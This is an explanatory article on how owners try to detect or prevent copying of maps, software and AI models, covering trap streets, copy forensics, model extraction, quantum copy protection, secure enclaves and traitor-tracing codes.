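# Systems designed so that copying them exposes the copier

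## What the claim says and why ordinary software makes it difficult

Owners of software, data and AI models sometimes build them so that copying either fails or leaves evidence of who did it. Mapmakers draw nonexistent streets to catch rivals who trace their maps. Cryptographers have proposed programs that nobody could duplicate, and AI researchers train models to give odd answers that would show up in a stolen copy. A stronger claim, which builds on these techniques, is that anyone who copies such a system thereby shows hostile intent. Systems of this kind have no settled name. "Non-replicable algorithm" could be confusing because learning theory already uses "replicable" in a different sense, for an algorithm that gives the same output on fresh data.

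The claim consists of four steps:

1. Copying leaves a trace.
2. Someone finds the trace.
3. The trace identifies the copier.
4. The copying shows hostile intent.

The *owner* here is the party that made or controls the system and wants to prevent or expose copying. The *copier* is anyone who makes or obtains an unauthorised copy, whatever their motive. A copier has *hostile intent* if they know that the owner forbids copying and copy the system to harm the owner or others, or to take what the owner withholds.

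Suppose a parcel firm has a small program that prices deliveries at 300 pence, plus 40 pence per kilogram and 2 pence per kilometre. The firm has added one exception, so that for a 7 kg parcel going 313 km the program returns 1,207 pence instead of 1,206. Some months later, a rival's website quotes 1,207 pence for the same parcel.

Each step can hold while the next fails. The extra penny may sit in the rival's program for years without anyone asking for that particular quote. If the firm does find it, the rival may have bought its software from a contractor, who could have got the program from any of a dozen people, and the penny would be the same in every case. And if the firm learns that one of its own engineers did it, he may have believed that his contract allowed it. Even if each step held nine times in ten, given that the one before it held, the whole chain would hold only about two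 times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66), and nine in ten is a generous figure for several of the steps.

### Copies, near-copies and coincidences

An *exact copy* of the parcel program is the same file, bit for bit, and returns 1,207 like the original. AI models can be copied the same way. A model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, the numbers that training sets and that determine its responses, and the weights are also a file, though often a very large one.

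A *functional copy* is a different program that behaves like the original on nearly all inputs. A rival can build one here by asking for three quotes: 1 kg over 10 km, 2 kg over 10 km and 1 kg over 20 km. These prices are enough to solve for the three numbers in the tariff and write a new program around them. The new program agrees with the old one everywhere except on the 7 kg parcel, where it returns the correct 1,206, so the rival gets everything of value in the original without the evidence of copying. A function is *learnable* if someone can reconstruct it efficiently from its inputs and outputs alone, as the rival does here.

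*Distillation* does the same with training instead of algebra: the copier collects a model's answers and trains another model on them. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* notes that this doesn't touch the source code, the weights or the internal design. Whether the copy inherits an oddity depends on the copier's goal. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) separates three goals: the same output on every possible input, which is the strictest; *fidelity*, which is agreement with the original on the inputs of interest; and *task accuracy*, which is getting the right answers. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) explains that a copier who wants fidelity treats the original's answers as the standard, including the mistakes. A copier who wants task accuracy has no reason to keep the mistakes, so a planted mistake may survive best in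 the kind of copy that is least useful to a commercial rival.

Similar behaviour can also result from *independent re-creation*, which is not copying. Another firm with the same fuel and wage bills may settle on the same tariff. *Copyright and DRM*, a textbook chapter on software protection, describes the most common copyright dispute of the 1970s, in which a programmer left for a competitor, the competitor's product suddenly gained several features of his old employer's product, and the two sides argued over whether he had taken the code or written it afresh. Similar behaviour cannot settle that argument. A copy can also differ from the original even when the copier knows exactly how the original was made. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* cites a study in which the copier had all the training data and training settings, and the best replica reached 93.4% fidelity. Since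 a well-informed copier can fall short of full agreement and an innocent developer with similar data might come close to it, there is no obvious level of similarity that proves copying.

### Why an exact copy carries no record of the copying

An exact copy contains everything the owner put into the original, but copying adds nothing to either. A computer copies a file by reading its bits and writing the same bits somewhere else. Reading does not change the original, and the copy matches it, so neither contains any record that the other exists. Tying the program to its machine does not help in principle. As Sattath (2022) points out in *Uncloneable Cryptography*, a pirate could duplicate the entire computer, including its processor, memory and disk, and both machines would then run the program. Quantum states are the exception, because no procedure can duplicate an unknown one.

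Evidence that someone copied ordinary data therefore has to come from one of four sources: physics, if the owner can put part of the program into something that cannot physically be duplicated; differences the owner planted beforehand; observation of the copying; or later use of the copy.

Copying can be observed only if the surrounding system records it, and ordinary computers record it poorly. In *Detecting Data Theft Using Stochastic Forensics*, Grier (2011) tried to establish from a disk alone whether someone had copied its files. Unix systems record copying a file the same way they record any other read. In his tests, Windows XP did not update a file's last-access time when he copied it, but it did update the last-access time of each folder, because the computer has to list a folder's contents before copying them. Copying a large folder therefore accesses every subfolder in a single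 pass, whereas ordinary work accesses some folders and leaves others untouched for months.

Grier turned this into a score for a suspected copying time *t*, calculated from all the subfolders that existed before *t*. If any of them was last accessed before *t*, the score is zero, because copying would have updated its access time. Otherwise the score is the share of them last accessed within a short window after *t*; he suggests 10,000 seconds, a little under three hours. In a simulation, the pattern was still clear 100 days after the copying. He then used the score in a real investigation of five folders. One that investigators already suspected had been copied scored above 0.3 at a date about 50 days earlier. Another, which nobody suspected, scored higher, above 0.9 at about 70 days earlier, but further inquiry showed that this copying was authorised.

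Virus scans and file searches can produce similar patterns, and some versions of Windows turn off access times by default, which leaves no pattern to find. Grier had not yet run blinded trials of the method, and he presents a high score as a reason to investigate further, for example by checking building exit records.

Later use of a copy can reveal more, because other people can then observe the copy. Vendors can spot large-scale counterfeiting by monitoring the serial numbers that products register online, according to *Copyright and DRM*. The same chapter describes software *birthmarks*, which are details of how someone happened to write a program. Litigation over the built-in software of early IBM PCs depended on the order in which the code saved and restored the processor's registers, its small internal stores. Two programmers working separately would be unlikely to make all the same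 choices. Neither method detects a copier who keeps the copy private.

### Invented streets on maps

Planted differences give the owner the most control. A *mark* is any deliberate feature whose presence in another system is evidence of copying, such as the extra penny. Some commercial publishers put false details into their street atlases to catch competitors, and Bodleian Libraries' *Why some maps lie and how they do it* (2020) gives their usual name, trap streets. Bridle's *Trap Streets* lists subtler variants that cartographers recount, such as a kink in a river or a systematic change to the last digits of coordinates. Google's map showed one street, Moat Lane in Finchley, north London, running straight across gardens and a house. It came from the TeleAtlas directory, on which Google had based its map.

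A surveyor who walked the ground would not have found Moat Lane, so if the street appears on a second map, it must have come from the first, directly or through another map. The street revealed where Google's data came from, but Bridle alleges no wrongdoing, since one company may use another's data with permission. Volunteers who build OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, have unknowingly added trap streets, and the project warns them of the danger. Argleton, a Lancashire settlement that never existed, disappeared from Google Maps in 2010 but remained in property, employment and weather databases. A false entry shows that data came from an earlier source, but not who copied it without permission or why.

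Honest mistakes also spread from map to map through copying. A voyage first recorded Pepys Island off Argentina in 1683, and it stayed on maps until 1839. The Bodleian Libraries page explains that such phantom islands persisted because cartographers reused old information. Some official maps also show streets that planners proposed but nobody built. Gizmodo's *The Fake Places That Only Exist to Catch Copycat Mapmakers* describes Agloe, a town in upstate New York that mapmakers invented as a trap and that later became real. After that, a careful surveyor could have recorded it without ever seeing the first map.

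Owners can respond by planting more errors. Bridle observes that a single trap usually looks like an ordinary error, but that across enough map sheets the errors form a pattern. If an honest rival's parcel program quotes a penny too high one time in a hundred through careless rounding, and these errors are independent, it will match one planted penny with probability 1 in 100 and five with probability 1 in 10 billion. But if both firms bought the same faulty distance table, their errors will match without either copying the other, much as mapmakers who relied on the same old voyage all showed Pepys Island.

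In a well-known British dispute, Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, cited stylistic evidence when it accused the Automobile Association (AA), a motoring organisation, of copying its maps. Ordnance Survey's *AA copyright breach settlement (FOI231143)* (2023) explains that the agency compared the two sets of maps and found its own distinctive styling in the AA's; Osborne Clarke's *AA loses way in map dispute* gives the width of roads as an example. Ordnance Survey denied planting mistakes, though Bridle treats the denial with caution because publishers routinely deny doing so. The AA had denied infringement, but in 2001 its owner, Centrica, agreed to pay £20 million and accepted that the AA had used Ordnance Survey originals as source material. Estates Gazette's *AA map copyright dispute settled* (2001) put the number of publications involved at more than 500. The copier was easy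 to identify because the AA published the maps, but the settlement did not establish what anyone at the AA knew or intended.

### False positives and missed detections

A test for copying can report copying where there was none (a *false positive*) or fail to detect a copy (a *missed detection*). With any given test, the owner can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other. For example, requiring a stronger signal before accusing anybody reduces false positives but lets more copies go undetected.

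In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) measured how well traps planted in text reveal that an AI model was trained on it. They planted a different invented sequence of words in each of a set of books, and a partner team trained a fairly small language model from scratch on a collection that included those books. They checked whether the model predicted the planted sequences better than similar ones that were not in its training data. No method they tried could detect short and medium-length sequences that appeared 100 times in a book. Sequences of 100 tokens (words or parts of words) that appeared 1,000 times gave an AUC of 0.75. AUC is the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen planted sequence above a randomly chosen unseen one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1.

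The paper calls that reliable detection. The result is good evidence that the trap leaves a trace, but a test that gets one such comparison in four wrong is weak evidence for accusing a particular company based on one trap. Traps can also go undetected when nobody is trying to hide copying, because AI developers often delete repeated passages from their training text and can remove the traps by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) tries to solve this problem with traps that vary slightly from one repetition to the next, but acknowledges that an informed and motivated opponent could still remove them.

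### Preventing, detecting and deterring

Marks detect copying but don't prevent it. To prevent it, software companies tried the *dongle*, a device that must be plugged into the computer for the program to run. *Copyright and DRM* describes the standard way to defeat a dongle, which is to go through the program with a debugger, a tool for inspecting code as it runs, and delete every call to the protection routine. This fails only if some critical part of the program is out of the copier's reach, as with the more expensive dongles, which performed part of the computation themselves. Schneier on Security's *The Fallacy of Trusted Client Software* argues that almost any measure stops the average user, but none stops a skilled attacker who controls the computer. The skilled attacker can also package the break as a tool that the average user can run.

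Deterrence depends on what the copier expects to happen. Many business programs displayed the registered user's name and company on the screen, which made people reluctant to lend copies to colleagues. This did not stop a pirate from registering under a false name, and if that name belongs to a real person, the mark falsely implicates them, which is called *framing*. Deterrence also conflicts with detection, because a deterrent works only if copiers know about it, whereas a trap street catches the most copiers when nobody suspects it. Brogan and Ralton, in *Hidden data could reveal if an AI model was trained on copyrighted material*, describe text traps that web publishers could hide from human readers while automated collectors still pick them up. Such a trap gives the copier no warning, so its presence in the copy is weak evidence of what the copier knew.

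Since the early 2010s, the software industry has largely moved to running programs on its own servers and selling access to them. Customers never receive a file they could duplicate, so making an exact copy requires a break-in or an insider. But customers still receive the program's answers, and three answers are enough to reproduce what the parcel program does.

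## Quantum programs and device-bound programs

To give customers a program whose copies won't work, the owner has to put part of it into something nobody can duplicate. This could be a quantum state, which is protected from copying by physics, or a chip engineered to resist copying. The quantum schemes have proofs, but these cover fewer programs than the phrase "uncopyable software" suggests.

### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

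A *qubit*, the quantum counterpart of a bit, can be in the state |0⟩, the state |1⟩, or a combination a|0⟩ + b|1⟩, where a² + b² = 1. (In general a and b are complex, but real numbers are enough here.) Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability a² and 1 with probability b², and leaves it in the state that matches the result. Whoever measures it therefore sees only a 0 or 1 and can't then recover a and b. Two combinations used below are |+⟩ = (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ = (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A different measurement distinguishes these two with certainty but gives a random result on |0⟩ and |1⟩, and no measurement reliably tells all four states apart.

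According to the *no-cloning theorem*, no machine can copy every state. Suppose there were one. Given |0⟩ and a blank qubit, it would produce |0⟩|0⟩, and given |1⟩ it would produce |1⟩|1⟩. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that what a machine does to a sum of states is the sum of what it does to each. The machine's output on |+⟩ is therefore

(|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2,

whereas two genuine copies of |+⟩ would be

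|+⟩|+⟩ = (|0⟩|0⟩ + |0⟩|1⟩ + |1⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/2.

These are different states, since measuring both qubits gives unequal results half the time for the genuine pair but never for the machine's output. So a machine that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly must fail on |+⟩.

Molina, Vidick and Watrous (2012) point out in *Optimal counterfeiting attacks and generalizations for Wiesner's quantum money* that the no-cloning theorem applies only to a machine that must copy every state perfectly. Ordinary computers can copy data because they only copy the states |0⟩ and |1⟩. A copier who accepts imperfect copies may also get around the theorem, so a security claim must quantify how well the best possible copier can do.

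### Quantum banknotes

The oldest scheme of this kind, which Wiesner proposed in a manuscript of about 1970, is for money. A bank gives each note a serial number and n qubits, puts each qubit at random into one of the four states above, and keeps a secret list of its choices. To check a note, the bank looks up the serial number and measures each qubit with the measurement that matches its recorded state. A genuine note always passes, and the check leaves its qubits unchanged.

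A counterfeiter doesn't know which measurement suits which qubit. Suppose he measures every qubit for 0 or 1 and prepares two fresh qubits in the state he saw. Both copies pass where the bank chose |0⟩ or |1⟩, but where it chose |+⟩ or |−⟩, each copy passes with probability 1/2 and both pass with probability 1/4. His average chance of success is therefore 5/8 per qubit. Molina and colleagues proved that the best possible attack reaches 3/4 per qubit, so it turns one n-qubit note into two with probability exactly (3/4)ⁿ, which is about 10⁻¹⁶ for n = 128.

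The bound covers only a counterfeiter who has one note and makes a single attempt. If the bank returns notes after checking them, a counterfeiter can alter one qubit, submit the note, see whether it passes, and repeat until he has worked out that qubit's state. The other qubits survive because the bank measures them correctly every time. *An adaptive attack on Wiesner's quantum money* (Nagaj, Sattath and colleagues, 2014) shows that an attack succeeds even if the bank destroys every note that fails and returns only valid ones. The scheme is safe only if the bank replaces a valid note with a new one after each check.

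Making the scheme more convenient also weakens it. In a variant that Molina and colleagues analysed, the holder measures the qubits at home as the bank directs and reports the results over an ordinary connection. The best counterfeiter then succeeds with probability (3/4 + √2/8)ⁿ for n qubits, or about 1 in 17,000 for 128 qubits. Getting back to 10⁻¹⁶ would take roughly 485 qubits.

Wiesner's notes are secure however much computing power a counterfeiter has, because only the bank can test them. If anyone can test a note, as a shop would want to, a counterfeiter with unlimited computing power can search through possible states until one passes. Publicly checkable money therefore relies on some problem being too hard to compute, as does copy protection, the equivalent for programs.

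### Copy protection as a game

A program has to compute something, not just pass a check as a banknote does. Aaronson asked in *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2011, first presented in 2009) whether a quantum state could let its holder run a program on any input without letting them make a second working program. Cryptographers define this as a game between an owner and a copier, called the pirate. The version below comes from *Quantum copy-protection of compute-and-compare programs in the quantum random oracle model* (Coladangelo, Majenz and Poremba, 2020).

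1. The owner picks a program from a known family and gives the copier a protected version of it.
2. The copier turns this into two parts, in any form, and gives one part to each of two users, who cannot communicate from then on.
3. Each user receives an input and has to return the program's answer.

The copier wins if both answers are right. Neither part has to resemble the original, so the definition covers functional copies as well as exact ones. The users learn their inputs only after they separate, so the copier can't work out the answers in advance. A copier can always pass the protected program to one user and let the other guess. For a yes-or-no program where both answers are equally likely, this strategy wins half the time, and a good scheme prevents any copier from doing much better.

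Aaronson's definition is more general. The copier buys k programs and tries to supply k + r users. The scheme is secure to degree δ if, on average, at most k + (1 − δ)r of the users answer correctly.

A protected quantum program can be run repeatedly if it gives the right answer nearly every time. Measuring a quantum state usually changes it, but a measurement whose result is almost certain changes it very little. If the expected result has probability 1 − ε, the user can restore the state to within about √ε of what it was. Aaronson also remarks that a program that worked only once would be copy-protected by definition, since anyone who could copy it could run it twice.

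A working copy is difficult to define. Aaronson, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *New Approaches for Quantum Copy-Protection*, describe a copier that produces two perfect programs with probability 1/3 and two useless ones otherwise. Each program therefore answers a random question correctly about a third of the time, so a definition that required better than half would count the attack as a failure, even though the copier succeeds completely in one case out of three. They solve this by measuring how good each program actually is, instead of averaging over what it might be. They also let the owner specify what "working" means. For a program that signs documents, any valid signature counts, even if the original would have produced a different one.

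### Functions that anyone can learn

No scheme can protect the parcel-pricing program described in the previous section. Its quantum version would still have to quote prices, and three quotes are enough for a copier to rebuild it as an ordinary program. The copier only needs to use the quantum program as any customer would, and they still have it afterwards because each use does almost no damage to the quantum state.

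Aaronson proved this for all learnable functions, including those that a copier can learn only approximately. If a copier can efficiently reconstruct a function from its answers, with errors on at most a fraction δ of inputs, no copy protection can make pirated programs noticeably less accurate than that. Copy protection also fails when the family of possible functions is small. If the firm is known to use one of 1,000 different tariffs, at most 999 well-chosen quotes are enough to identify it. Protection is possible only when there are too many candidate programs for anyone to narrow them down by asking questions.

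A password checker is an example of an unlearnable function. It computes a *point function*, which returns 1 on one secret string and 0 on everything else, so a copier who doesn't know the password can try millions of inputs and see only zeros. *Quantum Money from Hidden Subspaces* (2012) explains that protecting such a program would mean the holder could neither find the password nor prepare a second state that recognises it.

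Aaronson and colleagues showed how to protect every unlearnable program in an idealised setting where everyone has access to certain black boxes that compute without revealing how. The customer receives a *signature token*, a quantum state that can produce a signature on the bit 0 or on the bit 1, but not on both. For any input x, box A returns a random-looking number H(x) to anyone who submits a signature on 0. Box B returns the program's answer scrambled with H(x) to anyone who submits a signature on 1. An honest customer needs both values, and can get them by submitting each signature in quantum form without measuring it, then undoing the operation to recover the token.

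If a copier makes two working programs out of one, each must use both boxes, because the values from a single box look random. A program that worked without one of the boxes would provide a way to learn the function, which is assumed to be impossible. Someone could therefore run one program and intercept a signature on its way to box B, then run the other and intercept a signature on its way to box A. They would then have the two signatures that a token can never yield together. The full proof must also handle the case where the two programs are entangled, so that intercepting one signature spoils the other.

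Real programs are code, not black boxes. The nearest substitute for a black box is *obfuscation*, which rewrites code so that it still works but nobody can understand it. Aaronson and colleagues suggest using obfuscated code instead, but their proof doesn't cover obfuscated code.

### Detecting copies with a banknote

The same paper has a weaker scheme that leaves the program itself unprotected. Suppose a company sells a program that signs documents with a secret key.

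1. The company creates a quantum banknote of the publicly checkable kind. Its serial number is, say, 5281.
2. It embeds 5281 in the program as a mark that anyone can read but nobody can change without breaking the program.
3. It gives the customer the marked program, which is an ordinary file, together with the banknote.
4. To sign a document, the customer runs the file. The banknote plays no part in this.
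5. To check whether the package is genuine, anyone can verify the banknote, read its serial number, and compare it with the mark in the program.

Suppose a copier produces two packages that both work and both pass the check. If both banknotes have the number 5281, the copier has duplicated a quantum banknote. If one has a different number, the program in its package must carry that number too, so the copier has changed the program's mark without breaking the program. The scheme assumes that duplicating the banknote and changing the mark this way are both infeasible.

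The customer can still duplicate the file, and every copy will sign documents correctly. Copies fail only when someone asks for the banknote, and a person who knowingly uses a pirated program has no reason to ask. The copier can also sell the genuine package, banknote included, and keep using a private duplicate of the file, while the buyer's package passes every check. A successful check shows that no second package would pass, but it doesn't rule out other running copies of the program.

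The number 5281 identifies a package. The company can trace it to a customer if it kept a record of who bought each package, but that customer may have resold the program or had it stolen. The scheme also needs marks that nobody can remove while keeping the program working, and these are impossible for many programs, including all learnable ones such as the parcel program.

### Leasing software, and programs that nobody can protect

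Some owners might be satisfied if customers could not keep a usable program after returning it. In *Secure Software Leasing*, Ananth and La Placa define a scheme in which an owner leases a program as a quantum state. The customer runs it with an official procedure, and the owner can test a returned state with a secret key. In the fixed-term version, a customer who returns a state that passes the test keeps nothing that works with the official procedure. In the open-ended version, the customer never returns anything but cannot turn the leased state into two states that both work with that procedure.

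This is weaker than copy protection because it is restricted to the official procedure. Ananth and La Placa defend the restriction with the example of Microsoft Office, where pirated copies would do Microsoft little harm if they could not run on Windows. The operating system would then do the checking that copy detection leaves to users. But a copier who can modify the operating system can make it accept anything.

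Leasing gives an owner some evidence about individuals. In another of their examples, a company lends a test version to selected users. When the test ends, the company can use its own list to identify users who have not returned theirs and penalise them under the lease. A missing return doesn't prove copying, since the user may have lost the state or let it decay.

Ananth and La Placa also answered a question Aaronson had left open, whether every unlearnable program can be protected. They showed that, under two widely used cryptographic assumptions, some cannot. They constructed functions that nobody can learn efficiently from their answers, but for which anyone who holds a working program, even a quantum one, can extract a classical program that computes the same function. Someone who has the program, rather than just its answers, can run it on encrypted data and get the encrypted answer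 to a question they could not have asked unencrypted. The function is built so that this answer gives them what they need to extract the classical program. Since the result rules out leasing for these functions, it also rules out copy protection.

These functions are artificial, and no one would want to sell them, but they show that a universal scheme is impossible, so each class of programs needs its own proof. Aaronson and colleagues conjecture that any program that can carry an unremovable mark can also be copy-protected. They reason that in the impossible cases, a copier can recover the original program from any version of it, and so can also strip out a mark.

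### What has been proved for compute-and-compare programs

The best-studied class is *compute-and-compare* programs. Such a program applies a function f to its input and returns 1 if the result equals a secret value y, and 0 otherwise. The simplest example is a password checker. Another example is a program that accepts any licence key with certain secret characters in certain positions.

Coladangelo and colleagues protect a password checker with the four states from Wiesner's banknotes. The owner picks a random string v and encodes each of its bits in a qubit, using either |0⟩ and |1⟩ or |+⟩ and |−⟩. The password y determines which pair each bit uses. The owner also publishes a hash of v, a short digest that doesn't reveal v. To test a password x, the user decodes the qubits as if x were correct and compares the hash of the result with the published one. Since a password with one wrong character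 would decode most of the qubits correctly, the owner first scrambles y so that a near miss is no better than a random guess. In the compute-and-compare version, which checks whether f(x) = y, the owner publishes f and protects only y.

The scheme works because a copier who doesn't know y cannot split the qubits so that two separated users, each told y afterwards, can both recover v. Earlier work had shown that the chance of both succeeding shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits. But a user in the copy-protection game needs only to answer yes or no, which is much easier than recovering v, so the proof guarantees only that a copier fails with a probability of at least about 1 in 10,000. The paper describes this guarantee as very weak. For leasing, it proves that the same design leaves a copier with only a negligible advantage over guessing, even if the copier ignores the official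 procedure.

Both proofs treat the hash as a perfectly random function, a common idealisation in cryptography. Ananth and La Placa's own leasing scheme for a subclass of these programs avoids this idealisation but assumes that powerful obfuscators exist. Coladangelo and colleagues list later improvements by others, including a leasing scheme for compute-and-compare programs that needs no unproven assumption and a copy-protection scheme for password checkers that has negligible risk but still uses the idealised hash. Password checkers now have good protection in theory. The original scheme's quantum state is fairly simple to store because each qubit is kept separate, but running the program still takes a general-purpose quantum computer.

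### Results since 2023

Password checkers are much simpler than commercial software. In *How to Use Quantum Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Coladangelo and Gunn (2023) looked for the best copy protection that any given program can have. They define an obfuscator that turns any quantum implementation of a function into another, without revealing which implementation it started from. Suppose that some copy-protection scheme works for a program. Obfuscating the plain program and obfuscating the protected one give indistinguishable results, so a copier who could duplicate the first could also duplicate the second. That copier could then break the original scheme by obfuscating the protected program and duplicating the result. Obfuscation therefore protects the program at least as well as any scheme that exists, even one that nobody has discovered.

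The argument leaves open which programs can be protected. To address this, Coladangelo and Gunn look at programs that an owner can *puncture*, which means writing a version that works on every input except one and gives no help with the missing answer. Copying the obfuscated program is then at least as hard as finding the missing answer from the punctured version. Many cryptographic programs have this property. Coladangelo and Gunn say that current understanding doesn't extend to complex software such as video games, whose behaviour comes with almost no formal guarantees. Their obfuscator also relies on an idealised quantum black box that they don't know how to replace with something real.

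Owners may also want to know whether someone copied the program while it was on another person's machine. *Proofs of No Intrusion* (Goyal and Raizes, 2025) describes a test that a client with an ordinary computer can use to check whether a hacker has stolen data from a quantum server. The test does not destroy the data. The simplest case is a decryption key that nobody can clone. The client encrypts a random message and asks the server to decrypt it. If the server succeeds, it still has the key, so nobody else does.

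Measuring stored data directly would destroy the quantum state that protects it, so the client sends encrypted instructions for preparing a second, temporary state. The server prepares this state, combines it with the stored one, measures only the temporary part, and reports the result, which the client checks against a secret. The test slightly changes the stored state, but the client knows the change and can send an encrypted correction, so the client can repeat the test as often as it likes.

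In the security game, a break-in splits the server's contents between the server and a hacker. The hacker later receives the decryption key and unlimited computing power. The proof shows that there is a negligible chance that the server passes the next test and the hacker also recovers a random message. Passing is therefore strong evidence that nobody has taken a usable copy. A failed test doesn't prove theft, because faulty storage could also cause it, and even after a real theft it doesn't identify the thief. Goyal and Raizes have proofs for encrypted data, decryption keys and signature tokens, and list general software as an open problem.

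### Binding a program to a device

Existing hardware can provide some of this protection, but it requires trusting whoever made the hardware. In principle, a pirate could copy a program tied to one computer by duplicating the entire machine. A *physical unclonable function* (PUF) makes this impractical. It is a circuit whose behaviour depends on tiny accidental variations in manufacturing, which even the manufacturer can't reproduce. Different chips return different responses when sent the same number as a challenge. An owner can record some of a chip's responses before shipping it, then repeat those challenges later to confirm that it's the same chip. Alternatively, the chip can derive a secret key from its responses, and the owner can encrypt the program so that only this chip can decrypt it.

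Encrypting a program for a particular chip protects it until the chip decrypts it. Anyone who can read the memory at that point gets an ordinary copy that runs anywhere. The chip's responses can also be learned. For several designs, researchers have trained a model on collected challenges and responses to predict the rest, which gives them a software imitation of the supposedly unclonable chip.

A *secure enclave* is a region of a processor that is meant to protect a program while it runs. It keeps its memory encrypted or isolated so that even the computer's administrator cannot read it. Before sending a secret program, the owner requests an *attestation* from the processor, which is a statement of what code the enclave is running, signed with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The owner has to trust that the manufacturer keeps its signing keys safe, that the design has no flaws, and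 that nobody can infer the enclave's contents from side effects such as timing or power use. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted attestation keys from Intel's SGX enclaves. With such a key, an attacker could make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave and receive the programs owners send to it.

A *one-time program* runs on a single input and then stops working. As Aaronson and colleagues describe it, the user learns the result for that input and nothing else. The standard construction uses simple memory devices that each hold two secrets, release whichever one the user picks, and erase the other. Each bit of the input has its own device, with one secret for 0 and the other for 1, and the user needs one secret from every device to run the program. Quantum programs still need these devices, which must erase reliably even when the holder tries to stop them. Since each program gives only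 one answer, the owner can limit how much a customer learns by selling them only a few, though three would be enough to reveal the parcel tariff.

### Neural networks that answer queries

Copy protection in Aaronson's sense offers little to the owner of a neural network that people query. Customers have no program to duplicate if the network runs on the owner's servers, and if they run it themselves, they can still make a functional copy by distillation. Aaronson's result on approximate learning implies that if distillation produces a model that agrees with the original on 90% of queries, no quantum encoding can prevent copies that are about that good.

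The positive results don't seem to fit neural networks either. Coladangelo and Gunn's method requires that an answer be impossible to guess once it is removed from the program, but a neural network is useful because its answers to similar questions are related. A protected network would also have to run entirely on a quantum computer. And many AI models choose their words partly at random, so each answer would damage the quantum state unless the owner fixed the random choices beforehand.

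Copy detection would be less demanding, because the network could run on ordinary hardware with only a banknote attached. But it needs a mark that no copier can remove without ruining the network, and distillation produces a new network that the owner never marked. A proof of no intrusion could in principle protect an encrypted backup of the weights. But once a server decrypts the weights to answer a question, they are an ordinary file, and copying them then leaves no trace in the quantum state.

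Enclaves are the most practical of these options, since they can keep the weights encrypted everywhere outside the protected hardware. They make an exact copy harder to obtain while that hardware remains secure. If a copy gets out, its bits are the same whoever took it, so the enclave doesn't help the owner determine whether the copier was a customer or a technician.

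## Giving each recipient a different copy so that a leak names its source

To trace a leaked copy to its source, an owner needs copies that differed before they went out, so the owner usually gives each recipient a slightly different version and records who has which. Film studios do this with advance copies, and an AI developer could do it with the companies that host its model. But recipients can compare their copies and combine them into a version that matches none of the recorded copies. Even a perfect match identifies only the recipient whose copy leaked, and someone else may have leaked it.

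### Finding whose keys a pirate decoder contains

A pay-television company broadcasts one scrambled signal, and each subscriber's decoder needs keys to unscramble it. A subscriber who sells copies of the keys takes less risk than one who rebroadcasts films, because keys are short and the buyer can use them in private. *Tracing Traitors* (Chor, Fiat and Naor, 1994) introduced ways to find the source of such leaks. In this literature, a *traitor* is a subscriber whose keys end up in an unauthorised *pirate decoder*, and *traitor tracing* means identifying at least one traitor from the decoder.

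In a simplified version, the company splits the key to each film into 100 pieces, and a decoder needs all of them. The company makes 20 different keys for each piece and broadcasts the piece 20 times, encrypted with a different key each time. Each subscriber gets one random key from every set of 20, or 100 keys in total. Every subscriber can decrypt every piece, but it is very unlikely that any two have the same 100 keys.

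Suppose three subscribers pool their keys and build a pirate decoder with one key for each piece. To find out which keys are in it, the company feeds it test broadcasts in which nonsense replaces the piece encrypted with one particular key. If the decoder stops working, it uses that key. At least one of the three subscribers must have supplied 34 or more of the 100 keys. An innocent subscriber has a 1 in 20 chance of matching each key, which gives about 5 matches on average, and the chance of 34 or more is less than 1 in 10¹⁷. The company can therefore accuse anyone with at least 34 matches. It may not catch all three, since the decoder might contain almost no keys from two of them.

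Traitors can also hide their keys inside code that nobody can understand. Zhandry's *White Box Traitor Tracing* explains that most recent schemes ignore the code and look only at what the decoder can decrypt. Suppose the subscribers are numbered from 1 to 1,000, and the company can make test broadcasts that only subscribers with numbers above z can read. A decoder built from subscriber 640's key works at z = 639 and fails at z = 640, and the company can find this point in about ten tests by halving the range each time. If subscribers 212 and 640 collude, their decoder can change its behaviour only at those two numbers, because telling a test at z = 300 from one at z = 301, for example, would require subscriber 301's key.

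These tests work because the keys behave differently on some broadcasts. Zhandry argues that this is unavoidable. If all keys behaved identically, a traitor could run their key through a strong enough obfuscator, and the result would look the same regardless of which key they used. Unless such obfuscators are impossible, an owner who wants to trace copies of a program has to accept small differences in how the copies behave.

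The owner also has to decide who can run the test. If it requires a secret, the owner can't easily prove the result to a judge without revealing the secret. If anyone can run it, the judge can repeat it, but strangers can also run it on people who have leaked nothing. Zhandry gives the example of political dissidents whose encrypted group chat uses keys that contain their identities. Government agents could work out who the members are by posting test messages and watching who responds. Zhandry proves that no scheme can prevent this if anyone can trace a decoder just by querying it. His alternative requires inspecting the decoder's code, which a remote attacker never sees, but it is too inefficient to be practical.

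### Comparing copies and mixing them

A subscriber can also pass on the unscrambled film, and tracing that leak requires marks in the film itself. Boneh and Shaw's *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data* represents each recipient's marks as a *codeword*, with one symbol for each place where copies can differ. A *tracing code* is a set of codewords, one per recipient, that lets the owner trace a leaked copy to its source. The theory relies on the *marking assumption* that recipients who compare copies can change the marks where their copies differ but not where they agree.

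For example, the parcel firm from the first section might choose three obscure parcels and make each contractor's program quote either the correct price (0) or a penny too much (1) for each. Alice's codeword is 110, Bob's is 101 and Carol's is 011. Alice and Bob compare their programs' quotes for many parcels. They don't notice the first marked parcel, because both programs quote the same wrong price for it. They see that the programs quote different prices for the second and third, and can pick either price for each, so they can make a program with the codeword 100, 101, 110 or 111.

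If Alice and Bob choose 100, they give themselves away, since no other pair could have made it. If they choose 111, it matches none of the three contractors' codewords, and any two of the three could have made it. The firm can tell that at least two of them colluded, but no contractor belongs to every possible pair, so it can't safely accuse anyone. If a fourth contractor, Dan, has the codeword 111, the firm will probably blame him.

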